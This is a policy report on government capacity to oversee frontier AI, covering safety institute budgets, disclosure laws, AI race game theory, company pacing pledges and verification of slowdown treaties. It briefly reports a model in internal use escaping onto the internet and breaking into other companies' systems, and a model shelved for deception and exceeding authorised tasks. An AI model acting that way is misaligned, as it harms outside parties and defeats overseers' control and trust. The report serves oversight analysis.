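| AI Office (European Union) | More than 125 in 2025 | About €46.5 million at its start | Can demand documents, test models and order changes or withdrawal |
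| China AI Safety and Development Association | No public total | No public budget | None; the internet regulator approves public services |

The US government's CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, the administration renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That second task may make those governments less willing to trust the center's findings.

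CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described plans to move three senior officials out of CAISI. They would report partly to Kratsios, whose office has a budget of just $8.0 million, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Some observers hope the move will bring CAISI more money and attention, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to suit the White House or the industry.

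The public also sees less of CAISI's work than before. On June 26, Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped by November. Its website does carry an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress estimate that CAISI needs at least 184 staff and $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. With a salary of $195,200 each, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, 184 people cost about $65 million. A 10% allowance for overhead raises this to $71 million, and another 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing bring the total to $84 million. At the same cost per person, CAISI's current $10 million would pay for about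 28 people, with nothing left for computing.

The Institute for Progress also estimated that a smaller CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests but would have little time to work with industry or other countries. Under the president's budget request for 2027, NIST would spend a similar amount on CAISI, $28.0 million (NIST, 2026). A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would have to do.

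The companies spend far more than any of these sums. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Microsoft planned about $170 billion of capital spending for the year, or $84 million about every four hours and twenty minutes. Most of that pays for data centres and equipment, which a testing institute needs in much smaller amounts. Pay is a fairer comparison. In 2025 Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times. That is about $62.5 million a year, while the annual salaries of all 184 people at the enlarged CAISI would total about $36 million.

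Britain already spends about as much as the Institute for Progress recommends. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, and companies let it test leading models before release. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes the extra £120 million. Yet The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that in late November the institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. More money can help the institute look for better methods, but nobody has invented them yet.

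The EU has given its AI Office more legal authority than either of these institutes. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand a company's documents, test a model, using its source code if necessary, and order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But its staff also promote AI in European industry and fund research, so only some of them work on frontier safety. In 2025 the office sought about €9 million of outside technical help. That is sensible for a new regulator, but companies may still find it easy to argue with officials who depend on contractors.

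China's closest equivalent to a safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its members do research and meet foreign institutes. The Cyberspace Administration of China does the regulatory work, and had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. A 2024 technical standard requires companies to test such services with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, many of them about forbidden political content. China therefore has a working routine for checking models before public release, but officials who can assess a chatbot's political content may not be able to tell whether the underlying model can improve itself.

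### What companies have to disclose

The European and Chinese rules largely pass over models that a company uses only for its own research.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models that companies use internally, but Fist and colleagues find that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a serious incident in 2026, when a model in internal use got onto the open internet and broke into other companies' systems.

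American AI companies are required to publish almost none of the facts that would show how fast AI self-improvement is going. These include how much better their internal models are than the ones they sell, what share of experiments AI designs, how often a person reviews the work, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of this voluntarily and could stop at any time. Each chose its own measures, so Anthropic's figure (26% of research led by AI) can't be directly compared with OpenAI's (3.1 agent workdays per human workday).

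The US government briefly had better access. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on national security supplies, to privately collect information from frontier AI companies. In September it proposed a rule to make this reporting regular, but never completed it.

The FRONTIER Act would restore part of this. Companies would have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fist and colleagues would legally require companies to disclose publicly only how they manage risk. They prefer that companies publish the wider figures on automated research voluntarily, and they hope that employees and industry bodies can revive the industry's earlier openness. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published detailed information on the design and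 training data of GPT-3.

That habit faded once the information became commercially valuable, and there is little reason to expect it back while the companies compete so hard. A company with an alarming result would also have the strongest motive to keep quiet. Confidential reports to the government would avoid giving secrets to rivals, but the government would need staff who can understand them. According to the Institute for Progress, policymakers seldom get briefings on frontier AI, and those they get tend to be vague and sanitised. METR's assessors could see the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, but officials relying on the published report could not.

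Access also doesn't always reach the agencies that need it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend American power stations, hospitals and other essential services. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with much improved hacking abilities, CISA still lacked access to it.

### A fast response: lattice cryptography

Governments can judge a technical finding quickly under the right conditions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography. Lattice cryptography hides information in problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so NIST has standardised replacements. The two main ones, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices.

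Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. The number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger, but faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 1,024, a polynomial algorithm that takes n³ steps would need 2³⁰, a typical quasi-polynomial one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would need 2¹⁰⁰, and an exponential one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need 2¹⁰²⁴. An attack of this type could be a great theoretical advance and still be useless against a real system, or it could lead to much stronger attacks.

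A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, responded by the next day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* concluded that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. On December 3, NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

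The speed came largely from work done years earlier. NIST opened a public competition for the new standards in 2016, and cryptographers around the world spent the following years trying to break the entries, sometimes successfully. In 2022, for example, two researchers in Belgium broke an entry called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. By 2026 plenty of people outside the companies understood lattices and had no stake in Anthropic's reputation.

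The experts also had a narrow question to answer, which was whether the attack applied to the particular lattices in the standards. They did not have to spend much time checking the mathematics, because a computer had checked the proofs. When the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced an even more threatening quantum attack on lattices in April 2024, without a machine-checked proof, specialists needed eight days to find the fatal error. The timing of the panel's assessment in 2026 suggests that its members saw Anthropic's papers before publication, which would also have helped.

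The answer was also easy to act on, since nobody had to change course. A worse answer would have required replacing methods already in use, which is slow. Researchers published the first serious attack on SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data has not changed, in 2005, and NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to remove the last of it. NIST has at least chosen some backup methods that use different mathematics, but billions of devices would have to switch to them.

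Much less of this would apply to a discovery that a model could run most of a company's research. No computer can prove such a claim. The evidence consists of internal records and human impressions, and even METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic produced only a rough estimate of the speed-up. There is no official standard for how much automation is too much. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the papers on lattices, which reflected well on Claude, but it would have a reason to withhold a finding that might lead the government to restrict its research.

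Some of the arrangements would still be easy to copy. A government could name a panel of independent experts now, arrange for companies to show them serious findings before publication, and set out in advance what kinds of results would require action. It would also have to keep funding the scientists who support the panel. The 2027 budget request would protect NIST's work on AI and cybersecurity but cut its laboratory programmes overall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to NIST.

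### Do better-prepared countries perform better?

Experience with COVID-19 gives reason to doubt that resources such as a staff of 184 and a budget of $84 million predict results. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their laboratories, emergency plans and other preparations for an epidemic. The United States came first, Britain second and Vietnam 50th. By the end of April 2021 Vietnam had reported 35 deaths from COVID-19, while the United States had reported more than half a million.

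In *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19*, published in the *Lancet* in 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared infection rates, and death rates among the infected, across 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted for conditions that a government could do little about in a crisis, such as the age of the population, and then tested whether national characteristics, including preparedness scores, explained the remaining differences. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either rate.

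Trust was a better predictor of how countries fared. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%.

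That assumption is quite uncertain. Trust may partly result from good government, since people have more reason to trust officials who have served them well before. Danes also have decent sick pay, which makes it easier to stay at home with a fever. A comparison between countries cannot easily separate the effects of trust, good government and sick pay.

Critics also think the study underrated preparation. It adjusted for national income, and rich countries tend to be better prepared, so the adjustment may have hidden some of the benefit of preparation. Countries with weak health systems also missed many infections and deaths, which made them look more successful than they were. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for this by using estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher preparedness scores had lower mortality. Several of these researchers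 had worked on the index, but their objection to the data is a good one. Vietnam's early success also did not last. More than 30,000 people died of COVID-19 there in 2021, most of them after the Delta variant arrived.

The two studies can be partly reconciled, because laboratories and plans help only when leaders use them and other people cooperate. In 2020 the United States had excellent laboratories, but its official COVID-19 test was faulty, and for several weeks its regulators made it hard for anyone else to offer a better one.

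A pandemic response depends on millions of people wearing masks and staying at home, but a limit on automated AI research would need perhaps a dozen companies to comply, so public trust would matter mainly through elections. The agency would need the trust of the companies that give it their secrets, of both political parties, and of foreign governments that have to believe its findings. Fist and colleagues think that managing the pace of AI would be impossible without an authority that all of these groups trust. If so, CAISI's changes of director and its move towards the White House could harm it more than an extra $17 million would help.

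### AI as a tool and as a burden

AI could increase governments' capacity to act as well as strain it. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in using AI and that the gap will become dangerous. Officials without good AI tools would struggle to understand, let alone oversee, companies that had them. A government that waited too long might also rush to adopt AI during a crisis, with little time to check whether the systems were safe.

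Approval delays matter more for AI than for most technology. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, an agency that takes a year to approve a model will be using one that can only complete tasks an eighth as long as the current best model can.

Governments have started to catch up, at least in the number of projects. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies had 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 the year before. This count does not show whether the uses help. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants reported that an AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but Britain's business department found no solid evidence of higher productivity when it evaluated the same assistant. Officials may overestimate their gains, as Anthropic's engineers probably do.

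Vaintrob also warns against adopting AI carelessly. Someone could tamper with a system that advises ministers, and a faulty model could make the same mistake in thousands of cases. Dependence on AI companies is another problem. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits are a generous gift to biosecurity, but a government that relies on two companies for its defences may hesitate to punish them. Excellent AI could also make a government harder for its citizens to restrain.

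Meanwhile, AI increases institutions' workload. The research site arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. From October 1 it allowed each submitter only two papers a month, a limit it described as a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The limit does not restrict how many people submit, and total submissions rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported.

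Public agencies often cannot cap the number of submissions they receive, because citizens have a right to apply, appeal and object. American regulators generally have to consider significant public comments before they make a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of the fakes were easier to spot because they repeated the same few texts, but a language model can word each comment differently.

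The same technology can help officials sort through consultation responses. In 2025 a British government tool called Consult grouped more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and it identified nearly the same themes as officials working by hand. Officials could not have used it to check which responses came from real people.

An institution falls behind when work arrives faster than its staff can finish it. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches from unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than seven a day, according to figures in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, which links many of the new cases to AI. If the regulator's staff could handle ten reports a day, they would have kept up in the spring. In October, even with an AI tool that tripled their speed, their backlog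 would have grown by about 22 reports a day.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to CyberScoop. In the last week of November, attackers hit the British ministry that pays pensions and benefits, and Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that they had used AI, The Straits Times reported. The centre found that the autumn's attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not of a new kind, and judged that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. The capacity to deal with this danger therefore depends largely on thousands of hospitals, councils and firms installing their updates on time, and on an agency with enough staff to help those that don't.

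In the United States, that agency is CISA. By August 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff, and House Democrats were asking what it could no longer do (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). The president's 2027 budget would cut its funding by another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*).

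## Why do companies and countries race when many say they would prefer to slow down?

A government with enough staff and legal power could slow its own country's AI companies, but their foreign rivals could carry on. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how a group can keep racing even when every member would rather they all slowed down.

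### Two games

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company or country that slows down alone risks losing.

Suppose two companies face the same choice between slowing down and racing. The numbers show how good each result is for one of them.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
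|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it yields 2 instead of 0. Both companies therefore race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Trust does not help, because a company certain its rival would slow down would still gain by racing.

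The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The AI race would resemble this game if a company that raced ahead alone risked a disaster that hurt it too. In the table, only the payoff for racing alone would have to change.

| Stag hunt | Rival slows | Rival races |
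|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 2 | 2 |

If two companies have both slowed down, neither has a reason to speed up. But they can get stuck racing, because neither has a reason to slow down alone. A company does better by slowing down if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same.

In a stag hunt, trust and verification are enough to get companies to slow down, because a company that can see its rival slowing down wants to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification only lets a company detect that its rival has cheated, so the company also needs a way to deter cheating, such as a fine, a trade sanction or a threat to start racing again.

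That last threat works only if the companies discover cheating quickly. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every month, and each month there is a 10% chance that the race ends for good. A cheat's monthly payoff is 1 higher than under the agreement until the rival finds out, and 1 lower afterward, when both companies race. With these numbers, cheating leaves a company better off overall if it stays hidden for seven months, but not six. If faster AI development raises the monthly chance that the race ends to 20%, four months of secrecy is enough, so inspectors have to find cheating sooner.

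The game the players are in depends on how much they think winning is worth. "Whoever wins AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. For anyone who believes that, the best result is to race while a rival slows down. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the Senate talks, thinks the companies are "gambling with our lives". If Coxon is right, the winner could die along with everyone else, and the game is closer to a stag hunt. Bessent's remark fits both games, because in both, slowing down is a mistake when the rival is certain to race.

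Evidence that AI endangers the people who build it could therefore make cooperation easier. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions a similar argument about biological weapons. Countries have rarely used them despite a weak treaty against them, perhaps because the weapons might infect the side that uses them. But both sides have to see the danger. If American leaders came to think they were in a stag hunt while Chinese leaders still saw a prisoner's dilemma, the Americans would be right to expect China to race, and would race too.

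### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to win. The model is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, and simple enough to solve by hand.

Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.75, its AI has a 75% chance of working and a 25% chance of causing a disaster.

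A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. But it would already have won half the time, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point, an average loss of 0.5 points.

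At full safety, the gain from cutting safety is 0.67 and the loss is 0.5, so the team cuts. Each cut makes winning less valuable, because the AI is less likely to work. At a safety level of 0.75, the gain has fallen to 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.5, which equals the loss. Both teams stop there, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in the model each sets its safety at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 1.0, so its safety averages 0.5, and the chance of disaster doubles to 50%.

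If both teams have full information, the leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it ahead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, because its rival would overtake it at any higher level. The average gap between the two teams is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 52%.

The same equations give the risk for friendlier teams and for a more crowded race.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
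|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Knowing more about their own and their rivals' capabilities raises the danger, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take desperate risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Less enmity between teams greatly reduces the danger in all three cases, while going from two teams to five makes it much worse.

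The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out much of what matters in the real race. Its teams choose a safety level only once, and they cannot make agreements or punish a rival that neglects safety. The race ends when one team wins, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and can learn from one another's accidents. Governments and the public have no influence in the model. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race, but probably few of the people involved think this.

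*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing cannot last, because the leader does better by waiting for safety research to catch up. When it is in between, the firms may end up either racing or keeping pace with safety research, as in a stag hunt.

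Firms can prefer racing even when the risk of disaster is high. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep AI level with safety. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, both firms would prefer to keep level only if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade, Axios reports. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, so two firms that cared only about profit would keep racing. Executives who also valued their own lives and other people's would slow down at a lower risk.

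Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a large lead before its rival reacts. Knowledge is dangerous in the 2013 model because teams can use what they learn only to decide how many corners to cut, but firms that can respond to each other can also use it to make their restraint depend on their rival's. If companies had no agreement to slow down, a law that made them publish their progress might therefore make the race worse.

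An agreement between companies would not make them as careful as the public might want. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the contest to be first from two other reasons for going too fast, impatience and risk that falls largely on others. Both would apply even to a company with no rivals.

### What the companies did in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". A copy that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed (Fortune, 2026).

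Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter whose signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Their reason was that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

A company gives up very little by signing such a letter, so its signature is weaker evidence of what it wants than actions that require a sacrifice. Even a company in a pure prisoner's dilemma would like its rivals to slow down, and it could sign in the hope that they would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the letter's wording. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to the industry's warnings by saying that OpenAI had also worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for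 mandatory outside audits.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. In June the company offered to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

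This change makes sense in either game. A hunter who expects the others to leave will leave too, and will be sincere in offering to stay if they stay. But a company that never intended to slow down could make the same offer, knowing that nobody has yet built the means to verify and enforce a pause.

In September Anthropic began making promises that did not depend on what its rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, as banks do with some government supervisors. Altman said OpenAI would accept similar oversight. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the speed of progress, followed by an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

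Companies cannot simply agree to go slower, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. The lawmakers behind three state AI laws still urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei thinks some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support.

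On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal "speed limit" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will follow a weaker version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

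The mathematician Olle Häggström found Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days with each new model so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six of these waits would total 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. The real delay would be shorter, since a company could keep doing research with its previous model while it waited.

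Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh. Investors may have thought that customers would like a more careful company, or that two weeks would make no difference.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can evidently hold back a product without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this one back, since a model that deceives its users is a bad product, and shelving one model is much easier than slowing down the research that produces the next.

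### Why governments find it hard to agree

At an unusual meeting of the UN Security Council on September 23, Amodei and Altman asked governments to restrain their industry, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that such worries were no reason to pause AI or create new global institutions to constrain it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against dividing the world into technological camps and urged countries to promote open-source models. Promoting those models would make it harder in one respect to slow AI development, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

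Gridlock between countries has causes beyond those that hold up Congress. In *Gridlock* (2013), Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young argue that the institutions founded after the Second World War helped create a richer, more connected world that became too complicated for them to manage. They identify four causes: a growing number of powerful countries that must agree, old institutions that are hard to reform, problems that reach further into countries' domestic affairs, and too many international bodies with overlapping jobs.

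The growing number of powerful countries is less of an obstacle to agreement on AI than on climate change. Nearly all the frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the danger.

The other three causes apply more strongly. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, under rules that date from 1945. AI is also a harder problem than tariffs, because a government would have to let foreigners examine its private companies' most valuable secrets. And many bodies already deal with AI, including the UN, the G7, the G20, a series of AI summits and a network of national AI institutes. A government that dislikes what one of them proposes can turn to another.

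*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) shows how much a large group of countries can agree on without the two most important ones. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president and prime minister headed the list of signatories in September. The list also included the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 18 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They called for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call countries together when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

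*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. In the same week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement through the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. The two efforts may eventually help each other, but for now they are an example of fragmented international action on AI.

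The signatories have some influence over the race. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. If the Dutch and German governments made exports conditional on safety rules, chipmakers everywhere would have to take those rules into account. The call does not commit them to try this, and it would be a risky move for a medium-sized ally to make against the United States.

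The most important talks are between the United States and China, the two countries that did not sign. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

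An incident channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks may show each side that the other takes the danger seriously. That reassurance is valuable in a stag hunt, where each side would prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. But neither measure does much to restrain a government that believes it can win. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them, which would at least make a later agreement possible.

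### What a verified slowdown needs

In July the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues proposed a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would build more powerful AI slowly and openly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be transparent about everything except their models' weights, the numbers someone would need to copy a model. Such an agreement has to settle what starts and ends the slowdown, how each side checks on the others, and who rules on disputes.

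The trigger for a pause could be a date, an amount of computing or a test result. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities in testing should stop some of its work and notify the other developers, who would then stop similar work. This is appealing because nobody has to slow down before there is evidence of danger. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause in such a case. But a developer that expected to fail the test would have a strong reason to run it badly or not at all, so somebody else would have to run it.

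The trigger also has to work for automated research. Suppose it were set at the point where AI "leads" half of a company's research, in Anthropic's sense of the word. The company could then avoid reaching that point by having people approve more of Claude's plans without reading them.

Whether anyone will sign an agreement to pause depends partly on how the pause ends. If it ends on a fixed date, companies may spend the time buying chips and collecting ideas, then advance rapidly as soon as it is over. If it ends only when AI is proved safe, it could last for decades, because no one has agreed on what would count as proof. A reasonable compromise is a short pause that lapses unless the judge finds that AI systems still fail particular safety tests.

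Choosing the judge may be the hardest part. Neither American nor Chinese officials would accept a ruling from a body they thought the other country controlled. A panel with equal numbers from each country could deadlock, so the agreement would need a default. If the default is to continue the pause, the side that is behind can prolong it by forcing a deadlock, and if the default is to end the pause, the side that is ahead can do so whenever it likes.

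### Counting chips

Computing hardware is much easier to check than research, since a new research idea can fit in an email. Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and gives off enough heat for satellites with infrared cameras to detect.

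Random inspection works well if inspectors know where the chips are. Suppose a country secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors examine 300 registered chips chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one involved in the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if the country uses smuggled, unregistered chips for the run, inspectors will never find it by examining registered chips.

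Inspectors also have to work out what a chip is doing, because the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The company would later hand over a record of the training, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to check that they got the same snapshots. Inspectors would not need to see the whole model, though a company might still worry about what they learned.

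A limit on computing also weakens as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement each year, which would cut the computing needed to reach a given standard to one twenty-seventh in three years. A model that would be far over the limit when countries signed an agreement could be well under it by the time they renewed it. They would have to keep lowering the limit or find some way to slow research on algorithms too.

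### A ban and a threat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, but people could keep using today's AI systems. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit.

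The treaty would also prohibit research that moves towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaks of sensitive information, but they think racing would be worse.

The main objection to MIRI's plan is that governments would have to police ideas. Inspectors can count chips without knowing much about anyone's private life, but stopping a small group of researchers from working on better algorithms could require governments to watch what they read, write and discuss. Governments might later use the same powers against other people. The plan would be easier to defend if limiting computing power were enough on its own for long enough, but faster algorithms make that unlikely.

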